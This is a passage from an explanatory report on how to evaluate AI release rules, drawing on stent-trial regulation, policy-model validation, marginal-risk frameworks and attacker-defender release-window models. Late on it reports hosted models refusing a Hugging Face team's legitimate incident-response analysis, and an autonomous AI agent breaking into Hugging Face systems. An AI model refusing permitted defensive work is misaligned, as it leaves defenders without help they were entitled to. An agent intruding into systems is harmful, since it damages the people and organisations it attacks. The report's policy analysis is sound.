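In the case with more entry, a longer trial delays a stent but costs the manufacturer nothing, so every stent still enters. In the case with less entry, each manufacturer pays $1.6 million per month of trial and expects all its rivals to enter regardless, so it underestimates its profits. With 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents enter over the decade in the first case and 32 in the second. The true number probably lies between them, although Grennan and Town cannot prove it. This part of the model is calibrated, because the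 $1.6 million comes from an industry survey.

### Solving the model under other testing rules

To evaluate a rule that requires T more months of trials than Europe did, the analyst delays every new stent by T months and removes those that would no longer be profitable. The analyst uses the formula above to calculate doctors' new level of uncertainty, then recalculates which stents they choose and adds up the benefits over ten years, discounted at 1 percent a month. Repeating this for each T shows which one produces the largest total benefit.

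The best length is 16 months in the case with less entry and 17 in the case with more. Consumer surplus, the value of the chosen stents to patients and hospitals minus their price, rises by 5.2 or 6.7 percent. Total surplus, which also counts manufacturers' profits and trial costs, rises by 3.9 or 6.3 percent. US requirements were close to the best rule, judging by how much later stents arrived there.

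These gains leave out the evidence that Europe already gets from US trials. Including it shrinks the gain in total surplus to between 1.0 and 2.7 percent, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the United States dropped its additional tests and Europe changed nothing, Europe's total surplus would fall by 6.4 percent. The best rule for one region therefore depends on the other region's rule, and the same would be true for AI if one government's tests of a model informed users elsewhere.

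The answer also depends on the market. In each range below, the first number is for less entry and the second for more.

| Assumption | Best extra trial length (months) | Gain in consumer surplus (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16–17 | 5.2–6.7 |
| Europe also learns from US trials | 11–13 | 2.0–3.1 |
| Trials cost five times as much | 7–17 | 1.7–6.7 |
| No stents on sale before 2004 | 7–8 | 5.4–6.1 |
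| Quality of new stents varies half as much | 1–5 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Quality of new stents varies twice as much | 19–19 | 12.1–13.7 |
| Trials are one-fifth as informative | 0–1 | 0.0–0.1 |
| Trials are five times as informative | 10–12 | 14.2–15.3 |

If no older stents were available, patients would lose more by waiting, so the best trial would be about half as long. The best trial is also shorter when trials are very informative, because doctors soon learn most of what they need to know. If ordinary use taught doctors as much as trials do, at no extra cost, regulators would need no additional trials before sale. Total surplus would then be 15 to 18 percent higher than under the best rule that relies only on testing before sale.

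The most important thing these calculations all hold fixed is the stream of inventions. A stricter rule might discourage manufacturers from developing new stents, and Grennan and Town do not model that. The main results also hold prices at their observed levels, although letting manufacturers and hospitals renegotiate made little difference. Grennan and Town assume that each stent's production cost is half its lowest observed price. Both regions required basic safety testing throughout, so the data cannot show what would happen if a regulator abolished it.

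Applying the results to US policy also requires assuming that US doctors learn and choose as European doctors do, and that manufacturers that sell only in Europe could enter the US market at no cost beyond testing.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

A model can fit its data well because the researcher kept adjusting it until it did. To guard against this, Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, recommend using a hold-out sample, which is data the researcher sets aside while building the model and then tries to predict. A randomised experiment is especially useful for this because chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so a bad prediction for the treated group points to a fault in the model rather than a hidden difference between the groups.

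Mexico's PROGRESA programme, which began in 1997, paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Its evaluation randomly assigned 320 villages to get the payments and 186 to serve as a comparison. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model to data from the comparison villages and pre-payment data from the other villages, then used it to predict the effects of the payments.

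Nobody in the fitting data had ever received a school subsidy, and schooling was free, so its price never varied. Todd and Wolpin used children's wages instead. A family that sends a child to school gives up a wage w, and a subsidy b reduces that loss to w − b. In their simplest example, the chance that the child works is

F((w − α)/σ) without the subsidy, and F((w − b − α)/σ) with it

where α is the average value that families put on schooling, σ is how much this value varies, and F is the normal distribution function. If wages differ between families, the analyst can estimate α and σ and then put in any b. The full model adds births, time at home, progress through school and three types of family.

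For children aged 12 to 15, the model predicted that 74.9 percent of girls in the subsidised villages would attend school, and 74.4 percent did. For boys, it predicted 77.1 percent, and 76.3 percent attended. These close matches are weak evidence for the model because most of these children would have attended without the subsidy. Predicting the subsidy's effect is a harder test. For girls, the model predicted an effect of 10.1 percentage points when calculated from the treated villages' situation in 1997, and the experiment gave estimates between 7.9 and 10.3, depending on the method of comparison. For boys, the model predicted an effect of similar size, but the experiment found smaller effects that were mostly indistinguishable from zero.

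The model did worst for children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overpredicted attendance by 7.2 percentage points for girls and 8.4 for boys, although the experimental estimates for these small groups are imprecise. It also overpredicted the wages of working children, by about 10 percent for boys and 28 percent for girls, which is worrying because the model uses wages to stand in for a subsidy.

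Such a model can compare programmes the experiment never tried. Todd and Wolpin predict that the original payments would eventually add 0.54 years of schooling per child. Paying only for sixth grade and above, and raising the payments to keep the total cost the same, would increase that gain by about a quarter. An unconditional grant of 5,000 pesos a year would achieve only about a fifth of the original gain at roughly ten times the cost. The experiment supports these predictions only indirectly, and its support is weakest for the unconditional grant, which differs most from what the villages received. The model also ignores any rise in wages that might result if many children stopped working.

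It also assumes that families treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of a child's wages. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, could relax this assumption because they used the experiment's results to estimate their own model. But researchers can't independently test a model on the same results they used to fit it. Todd and Wolpin suggest first testing the model on the held-out group, then re-estimating it with everyone included.

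When there is no experiment, a change of rules can test a model. In 1982, one firm offered its older workers a bonus to retire. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise fitted several models to data from before the offer and found that a structural model predicted the departures better than a standard statistical one. Structural models do not always predict better. When Keane and Wolpin forecast young men's later careers, their structural model did better than a simpler model for white-collar work but worse for blue-collar work.

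### Checking predictions about mergers

Competition authorities use similar models to forecast how a merger will affect prices. The analyst estimates how customers switch when one firm raises its price, then solves for the prices the two firms would charge under a single owner. That owner has more reason to raise prices, because some customers who leave one firm will go to the other. After the merger, economists can compare the forecast with actual prices.

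In *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, Craig Peters (2006) compared predicted and actual fare changes for five US airline mergers of the 1980s. For Continental and People Express, a standard model predicted that fares would rise by about 6 percent, but they rose by about 29 percent. For Northwest and Republic, it predicted a rise of about 20 percent, but fares rose by about 7 percent. Peters attributed much of the error to factors the model held fixed, including airlines' costs and how they competed.

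Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), in *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, studied a merger of two painkiller sellers in Sweden. The merged firms raised prices by about 40 percent. The simulation models correctly predicted a large increase, but they wrongly predicted that the smaller firm would raise prices more than the larger one, and they underestimated how much competitors would raise theirs.

Much of the trouble in both studies came from predicting what firms would do, which is also the part of the stent model that Grennan and Town simplified most. An analyst of AI release rules should expect the same weakness in predictions about rival developers, who can change their prices, launch dates and research plans.

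### What AI releases have and lack

An analyst who wanted to repeat the stent study for AI models would have some of the necessary data.

| Ingredient | Coronary stents | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, comparable releases | 109 products in Europe over ten years, of two main types | Frequent releases, but with different capabilities and safeguards each time |
| Usage data | Monthly purchases at 788 hospitals | Developers' private logs for hosted models; no complete record for open weights |
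| Recorded harms | Deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures in trials | Incomplete reports, which may not show whether an attacker used a particular model |
| Different rules for the same product | European and US testing requirements | A few cases, such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model and are the closest match to a stent sold under two rules. But Anthropic chose who could use Mythos 5, so a comparison would have the selection problem. In the stent study, the same European doctors chose between stents that were in US trials and stents that were not. A developer could come closer to that design by using a lottery to decide which eligible hospitals or utilities get access first. An analyst could then fit a model to the organisations still waiting and try to predict the results for those with access, as Todd and Wolpin did in Mexico.

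The shortage of data on harms is a bigger problem for AI than it would have been for stents. Grennan and Town could infer a stent's value mainly from doctors' choices, on the assumption that doctors choose with their patients' health in mind. But the victim of a cyberattack doesn't choose which model the attacker uses. An attacker who pays more for a better model reveals how much they value it, but the analyst still has to find out how much it harms the victim.

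AI developers may be able to learn more from ordinary use than stent makers can. A developer that hosts its model can look for misuse in its logs from the first day. In the stent model, better learning after sale makes a long delay before sale less valuable. The same reasoning could justify a shorter delay for a hosted model if the developer can spot problems and respond before they do much damage, but it is much less persuasive for open-weight models.

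### Simulated people

Some researchers have started to simulate people when they lack data on real ones. They describe a person's age, job, income and other details to a language model and ask it what that person would do. An analyst could describe a thousand hospital security managers this way and ask how each would prepare for a six-month defender-first window, even though no such window has ever existed.

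Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tested how well this works for individuals. They interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which then answered survey questions as each person. The model matched people's answers 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers when asked again two weeks later. This is good evidence that a detailed interview lets a model reproduce someone's present attitudes, but predicting what that person will do after a change of rules is a different task.

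Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, compared a whole simulated economy with real data. Their simulated households are programs trained to copy the decisions that real households made in survey data (behavioural cloning), not language models. The simulated and real distributions of household consumption overlapped by 94.9 percent, but changes in individual households' behaviour, especially in working hours, were harder to predict.

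A simulation can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If one household spends $20,000 a year and another spends $40,000, a simulation that swaps the two amounts matches the distribution exactly but gets both households wrong. A policy evaluation depends mostly on changes in behaviour, so the overlap is weak evidence of whether the simulation would correctly predict behaviour under a new rule.

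The simulation's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8 percent of actual output, consumption and productive capital. It was less accurate for sudden turns such as the 2020 pandemic, but when Mi and colleagues supplied the fall in working hours themselves, it correctly showed output and consumption falling and then recovering. They also tested a policy change, extra government borrowing, and the simulation reproduced some of the short-run effects predicted by an established economic model. Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than a correct prediction of a real policy's effects, because both models could be wrong.

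In the study, a language model plays the government. It achieved 10.29 percent higher GDP during a simulated shock when it could first try out tax policies in the simulation. The GDP is also simulated, so the result shows that the language model made good use of the simulation, but not how well its policies would work in a real economy.

Cloned households are open to the Lucas critique because they copy decisions that people made under the old rules. Language models might do better because they can use a description of the new rule to predict how someone would respond. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests may poorly imitate a criminal deciding whether to attack a hospital. A model's training data may also include the results it is supposed to predict. Forecasting the effects of PROGRESA, for example, would be a poor test because researchers have been publishing those effects for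 more than twenty years.

A fair test needs results that were not public when the model used for the simulation was trained. For example, before a developer cuts its price for defenders or opens access to a new group, an analyst could record how simulated defenders say they would respond. The analyst could later compare those answers with the developer's logs of how many real defenders signed up and how much they used the developer's model.

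## Who would obtain the capability without a release

Withholding a model does not delay anyone who can get the same capability elsewhere. An analyst estimating the effect of a release rule therefore needs to know when each group would have found a substitute. In the stent study, hospital purchase records showed which other stents doctors could use. Attackers leave no such records, so researchers have mostly had to assume how quickly attackers find substitutes.

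### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging an open-weight release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. For example, a language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but it adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. Marginal risk covers only the harms in W, the total of benefits and harms that a full evaluation compares.

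An analyst using the framework from Kapoor and colleagues first names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but they did not show on their own that open models had made society less safe.

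Kapoor and colleagues also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, the models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and good defences were hard to find. They made the judgement about software flaws in early 2024, two years before Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws, and assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

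As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or count what people lose when a developer withholds one.

An earlier version of the idea, called counterfactual possession, covers defenders as well as attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether either group would obtain a piece of research even if it were not published. The people who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the research but not to produce it. For example, a moderately skilled criminal group could gain a lot from a released model, while a state intelligence agency might not need it and a complete novice might not manage to use it.

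### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk depends on what the analyst counts as already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models now available. Suppose cyberattacks cause 100 units of damage a year without AI, and each of five successive models adds 8. The fifth release then adds only 8 units relative to the post-AI baseline, but it brings the total increase over the pre-AI baseline to 40.

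OpenAI used a post-AI baseline for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with open and closed models that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. OpenAI had fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse before testing it but had not done the same to the other open models, so the comparison may have overstated what gpt-oss added.

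Such comparisons can also affect a developer's safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's framework at the time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The paper warns that the least careful company could then set the standard for everyone. Companies have no common baseline, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations don't systematically measure models against any baseline.

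Deciding whether to count models that rivals have not released yet is harder. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count them, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave out the argument that someone else will publish anyway and have researchers ask what decision they want the whole field to make.

Who would obtain the capability without a release depends on whether the analyst is evaluating one developer's decision or a rule that binds many. If one developer delays a model, its rivals would still release theirs, and ignoring those releases would exaggerate the effect of the delay. A rule that binds all developers would delay those releases too, so the analyst cannot treat them as given. A rule that binds only American developers would delay their models, but foreign developers would still release substitutes.

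### Acquisition rates

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* asks how long each group would take to get a substitute for a withheld model, rather than only whether a substitute exists. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, buy access through intermediaries or wait for a rival's release. Defenders such as small software projects and hospitals have fewer ways to get one. Commey treats opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easy to get, as a separate group.

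Each group has an acquisition rate, λ, which stays constant over time. Someone who still lacks a substitute is as likely to find one next month as in any later month. The chance of still lacking one after t years is

exp(−λt)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Rates for independent routes add up. If an adversary has a rate of 0.3 a year for theft and 0.5 for a rival's release (both invented), the combined rate is 0.8 and the average wait is 15 months.

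An immediate release gives the capability to everyone, including those who would have had it by then anyway. If the capability is worth q to a group, the release therefore adds, at time t,

q × exp(−λt)

Commey gives two cases, both with assumed values and a horizon of one year.

| Case | Group | Rate (λ) | Usefulness (q) | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders find substitutes faster | Adversaries | 0.2 | 1 | 0.819 |
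| | Defenders | 1.5 | 1 | 0.223 |
| Adversaries find substitutes faster, but the model is more useful for attack | Adversaries | 2 | 5 | 0.677 |
| | Defenders | 0.5 | 1 | 0.607 |

When defenders find substitutes faster, the release adds about 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders. Without the release, most defenders would have had a substitute within the year, but most adversaries would not. Adversaries still gain slightly more when they find substitutes faster, because the model's greater usefulness for attack outweighs the effect of their speed.

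Opportunistic attackers may have a rate near zero, in which case a release gives them almost the full value of q. The argument that attackers already have the capability would then fail for this group, even if it is correct about foreign intelligence agencies.

### When open release does better than control

Commey also measures how much time each group spends with the capability while the developer withholds the model. Time in the near future counts for more, at a discount rate ρ. The total is

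A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With Commey's baseline values, ρ is 0.35 a year, so a year from now counts about 30 percent less than today. Under restriction, adversaries obtain the capability at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, which gives adversaries 2.09 discounted years with the capability and defenders 1.90. Adversaries therefore have an advantage of about two discounted months, and they have some advantage whenever their rate is higher than the defenders'.

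This access imbalance isn't enough to justify releasing the model, because a release also empowers opportunistic attackers and no developer can reverse it. Commey brings these effects together in a simplified version of the model, in which harm rises in proportion to adversaries' capability and falls in proportion to defenders'. Open release does better than permanent control if adversaries' acquisition rate is above

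λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

where θ is a ratio of two amounts. The lower one is the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. The upper one is the net loss from a release if those adversaries could never have found a substitute, after subtracting the benefits to defenders and other users.

For example, suppose adversaries would do 100 units of harm with the model and the net loss from a release would be 60. Then θ is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.525 a year. Release does better if adversaries would otherwise find a substitute in less than 1.9 years on average, because they would soon do most of the harm anyway. If the net loss were 90, release would do better only if they would find one in under four months on average. If it were 100 or more, control would do better however quickly they found one, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses would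 cancel all the benefits of release. If the benefits were large enough to make release a net gain, release would do better even if adversaries could never find a substitute.

The threshold usually falls when extra defenders contribute more. A volunteer who maintains an obscure piece of software may fix flaws that no large company would look for, which favours wide access.

### What a defender-first window has to achieve

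Early access protects nobody until defenders turn it into working patches. In Commey's model, a window succeeds if a typical selected defender deploys protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The fraction gives the chance that defenders would win the race with unlimited time, and the bracket reduces it because the window ends.

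In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, μ = 0.5 and λ = 4, so defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11 percent of the time. The table gives results from the same formula for other window lengths and for the paper's baseline values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95.

| Length of window | Chance of success with baseline values | Chance with slow defenders and fast adversaries |
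|---|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 33% | 6% |
| Six months | 60% | 10% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

Extending the window from nine weeks to six months, as in the question about Mythos, nearly doubles the chance of success in the baseline case, but adds only four percentage points when defenders are slow and adversaries are fast. In that case, helping defenders work faster would be more effective. Doubling their deployment rate to 1 would raise the one-year chance of success from 11 to 20 percent.

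These percentages are not estimates for Mythos, because nobody has measured either rate and the Mythos window ended with a hosted model that had safeguards, while Commey's ends with open weights. The formula describes a single deployment, so it does not show how many defenders have access. A 60 percent chance of success is worth much less if the selected defenders maintain only a small part of the software that attackers target.

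### Comparing four policies

The full model compares permanent controlled access, a defender-first window of up to two years followed by safeguarded open weights, immediate safeguarded open weights, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. In the model, harm rises more than proportionally as adversaries get further ahead of defenders. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards, that the safeguards stop 62 percent of opportunistic misuse, and that they make defensive work 13 percent less productive.

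The 1.72-year window does best at the baseline values, but only narrowly beats immediate safeguarded release. Putting those values into Commey's equations shows where its lead comes from.

| Effect of waiting 1.72 years | Change in normalised welfare |
|---|---|
| Less opportunistic misuse during the window | +0.27 |
| Later irreversible loss from open weights | +0.17 |
| Smaller benefits to other users during the window | −0.22 |
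| Direct cost of delay | −0.17 |
| Contest between sophisticated adversaries and defenders | −0.01 |
| Total | +0.04 |

The window comes out ahead because it keeps the model away from opportunists for longer and postpones an irreversible loss. Defenders' head start over capable attackers, the usual argument for a window, contributes nothing to its lead. This is partly because the selected group is smaller than the whole community of defenders. Commey also assumes that selected defenders take an average of almost five months to deploy protection, but that everyone uses the model effectively as soon as it is public. When Commey tried delays of up to nine months after a public release, immediate safeguarded release beat the window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

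Commey's sensitivity analysis uses 2,048 combinations of values, spread evenly over chosen ranges for 13 inputs. Safeguarded open weights did best most often, and controlled access did best in 18.3 percent of the combinations. These shares would be probabilities only if every combination within the ranges were equally likely and values outside the ranges were impossible. There is no evidence for either assumption.

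The choice of ranges strongly affects the result. Controlled access did best at 7.7 percent of the points with narrow ranges. With wide ranges it did best at 32.3 percent, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4 percent. The wide ranges include more severe opportunistic misuse and slower adversaries, and controlled access tends to do well under those conditions.

The comparison is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. The table shows how often controlled access did best when each input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

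| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Rare, severe losses from controlled systems | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Adversaries' acquisition rate relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The relative speed of adversaries and defenders, the subject of the paper's title, matters no more than the chance of a serious failure at the developer, and much less than opportunistic misuse. A debate only about whether China or a criminal gang already has a similar model would leave out most of what determines the ranking.

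The 1.72-year window is the best length for only one set of assumed values, and it lies close to the two-year maximum that Commey imposed, so it should not be read as a recommendation. A window did best at 642 points, but at 118 of them its advantage was less than 0.01. When adversaries find substitutes more than about 2.2 times as fast as defenders, the best window is a few days in some cases and almost two years in others, and in both it barely improves on immediate safeguarded release.

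### How the assumptions affect the results

One open-weight release can give adversaries and defenders a substitute on the same day, as DeepSeek-R1 did for many users in January 2025. Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, which can exaggerate the danger that restriction leaves defenders behind. Suppose each group finds substitutes at an average rate of one per year. The chance that adversaries have a substitute after a year and defenders do not is 23 percent if they search independently, but zero if both are waiting for the same release and can use it equally well.

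A constant rate also poorly describes the wait for a rival's next model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, found in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every adversary had to wait between four and seven months, none would have a substitute after nine weeks and all would have one after a year. A constant rate with an average wait of five and a half months implies that 31 percent have one after nine weeks and 11 percent still lack one after a year. It would therefore make a nine-week window look less useful than it is and a one-year window look more useful than it is.

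Access in the model is all or nothing, but a real substitute may be good enough for one task and not for another. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on short cybersecurity tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Williams and colleagues argue that a competitor's model makes another model harmless only if attackers know about it, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They think the last condition is unlikely to be met, because models with different strengths can do more damage together. If it isn't met, a release would help even attackers who already had a substitute.

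Commey also assumes that the developer keeps its promise about when and how it will release the model. A developer that earns subscription revenue from hosted access may be tempted to release later than promised, and one that wants its model to become an industry standard may be tempted to release earlier. If people doubt the promised date, they will respond to the date they expect.

A related problem is that the model uses the same acquisition rate for adversaries, λ, under a short window and under permanent control. Commey explains the rate by the effort adversaries choose to make, but calculates the payoff as if the restriction were permanent. An adversary who expects to download the weights in two months has much less reason to steal them. The Lucas critique therefore applies to λ, which a model of strategic choice by attackers and defenders would allow to change with the release rule.

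Commey describes the baseline values as illustrative. The sensitivity analysis never varies the discount rate, the share of defenders each policy reaches or how steeply harm rises with the capability gap. It also keeps the policies' benefits in a fixed order, with minimally restricted weights the most beneficial and controlled access the least. Commey considers this order the most consequential structural assumption in the model. Someone who thought open weights brought few benefits beyond those of a cheap hosted service would reject this order, and would probably find controlled access best more often.

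### Which inputs researchers could measure

Commey lists six quantities that the model needs and nobody has measured. Some would be much easier to measure than others.

| Quantity | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Time from access to working protection | Dates on which selected defenders got access, tested patches and installed them | Organisations may not want to share the dates |
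| Time other defenders need to find a substitute | Surveys of organisations still waiting for access | Deciding which substitutes are good enough |
| Legitimate defensive work that providers block | Providers' records of refusals and appeals | Telling defenders from attackers |
| Time sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute | Tests of rival models and traces left in attacks | Successful thefts may stay secret |
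| Attackers who depend on public release | Changes in low-skill attacks after a release | Other causes change at the same time |
| Extra protection from wider participation | Fixes by people outside the selected group | Working out who else would have found the flaws |

Developers could start collecting much of the evidence about defenders with their next early-access programme. Evidence about attackers is harder to get, which is a serious problem because opportunistic misuse had the largest effect on how often controlled access came first.

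AISI's figure of four to seven months measures the gap between release dates. Attackers may be able to use the capability later than that gap suggests, because they need time to notice a model, set it up and plan an attack, or sooner, if they steal a closed model. AISI also found that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. Falling prices matter most for opportunists, although these figures leave out the attacker's labour and the cost of getting into a target's network.

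Researchers also need to specify whose time they are measuring. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Describing defenders the same way would help too. When the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, it recommended running the model on at least 64 specialised chips. A national laboratory might have had a usable substitute within days, but a small hospital would not have.

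Even a defender with an account on a hosted model may be unable to use it for defensive work. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The response team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's recorded actions. Commercial hosted models refused the requests because the records contained real attack commands, so the team did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. An evaluator who checked only whether Hugging Face could use a leading hosted model would have recorded a waiting time of zero.

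## How attackers and defenders respond to a timed release

In Commey's formula for a defender-first window, attackers and defenders work at fixed speeds. But a bank with six months to prepare may work more slowly than one with six weeks, and attackers may search harder if they expect the bank to finish soon. Economists first studied this problem on a smaller scale by asking how long someone who finds a software flaw should wait before publishing it.

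### Deadlines for publishing software flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the company that makes the software, called the vendor, and publishes the details after a fixed period, often 90 days. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, asked how long this period should be. In their model, a public body sets the period and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor pays for the patch but bears only part of its customers' losses from attacks, so it tends to patch later than is best overall. Publication makes attacks more likely, which gives the vendor a reason to release the patch before the deadline.

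A simplified example with invented numbers shows why an intermediate deadline can be best. Suppose that a patch released on day s costs the vendor 8,100/s units, because hurried work is expensive. Attacks cause losses of 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret and 10 units a day once it is public but unpatched. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

| When the researcher publishes | When the vendor patches | Patching cost plus all attack losses |
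|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Day 57 | 712 |
| After 30 days | Day 57 | 442 |
| After 90 days | Day 90 | 180 |
| Never | Day 180 | 225 |

If the researcher publishes the flaw immediately, the vendor hurries to fix it, but attackers still have 57 days to use it. If the researcher never publishes, the vendor takes 180 days to fix it. A 90-day deadline halves that time, and the vendor can meet it.

Later data support the assumption that publication speeds up patching. In 2010, Arora, Telang and two co-authors analysed records from the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of flaws, and the website SecurityFocus. They found that publication made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any given moment. But Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites earlier evidence that publishing a flaw and releasing its patch both lead to more attacks in the short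 run. Vendors also often take longer than 90 days to fix a flaw. In Mosk's data on flaws reported by one major programme, the Zero Day Initiative, the large firms that later got early access to Mythos had been fixing only 28 percent within that time.

Keeping a flaw secret for a period protects users if attackers don't already know about it, the vendor patches it before attackers find it, and users install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. Christoph Landolt and colleagues argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that AI weakens all three conditions. Many people can now easily find the same flaw, and the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

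Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) found that publishing flaws can be the best policy only when attackers can easily search for unknown flaws. If AI makes searching almost effortless, attackers will find flaws whether or not anyone publishes them. Keeping one flaw secret then gives defenders little protection, but they can still get a head start if they receive the AI model first.

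### A game with a lab, an attacker and a defender

Landolt and colleagues describe a game in which a lab has a new model, and both the attacker and the defender have the previous one. The lab first commits to a window of W rounds, each representing a week. The defender gets the new model immediately, and the attacker gets it after W rounds. W ranges from 0 (an immediate public release) to 48 (the length of the game). The lab can also withhold the new model from both sides for the whole game.

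The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it. Each side can attempt one step on one flaw per round. The table gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, as estimated by a panel of language-model personas.

| Step | With Claude Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
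| Either side finds the flaw | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Attacker builds an exploit | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Attacker works backwards from a patch | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Defender writes a patch | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Defender tests the patch | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Shipping a tested patch takes one round and always succeeds. Users then install it gradually over nine weeks, which Landolt and colleagues set to match the software industry's average repair time of 63 days. The attacker can strike in every remaining round once it has an exploit. Each strike does 1 unit of damage multiplied by the share of users who still lack the patch.

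Landolt and colleagues solve the game backwards. Nothing after round 48 counts, so they can work out the best choices in that round for every position the two sides might be in, along with the damage that would follow. They then know what each position is worth at the end of round 47, which lets them work out the best choices in round 47, and so on back to the start. In symbols, the value of position s to the defender is

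V(s) = max over x, min over y of E[−damage + V(next position)]

where x and y are the defender's and attacker's choices, which can be random mixtures of actions. The attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, so each side chooses as if the other will make its best reply.

After solving the game for every possible window, Landolt and colleagues choose the one with the highest payoff to the lab:

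U(W) = defender's welfare − 0.05 × W

The defender's welfare is V at the start of the game, minus 0.05 for each action the defender takes. Withholding the model from everyone lowers the lab's payoff by 48 × 0.05. The penalty for delay cannot be estimated from public data, so Landolt and colleagues tried a range of values and chose 0.05 from the part where the lab's decision was not obvious. At that value, 20 weeks of delay lower the lab's payoff as much as one week of unimpeded attacks on one flaw. The formula assumes that the lab cares about all the damage defenders suffer. A lab that cared mainly about its own revenue would choose a shorter window.

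### Who finishes first

A step that succeeds with probability κ in each round takes 1/κ rounds on average. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the average times for a single flaw are

attacker has an exploit: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds
defender ships a patch: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds

An attacker who has only Opus 4.6 needs 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 rounds. Early access therefore turns the attacker's average lead of three weeks into a lead of a week and a half for the defender.

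This lead is small, and the race depends heavily on luck. At these rates, the attacker finishes first about 69 percent of the time when both sides have Mythos Preview, and still about 45 percent of the time when the attacker has only Opus 4.6. These figures exclude attacks that start from a shipped patch and apply only if the window lasts until the race is over.

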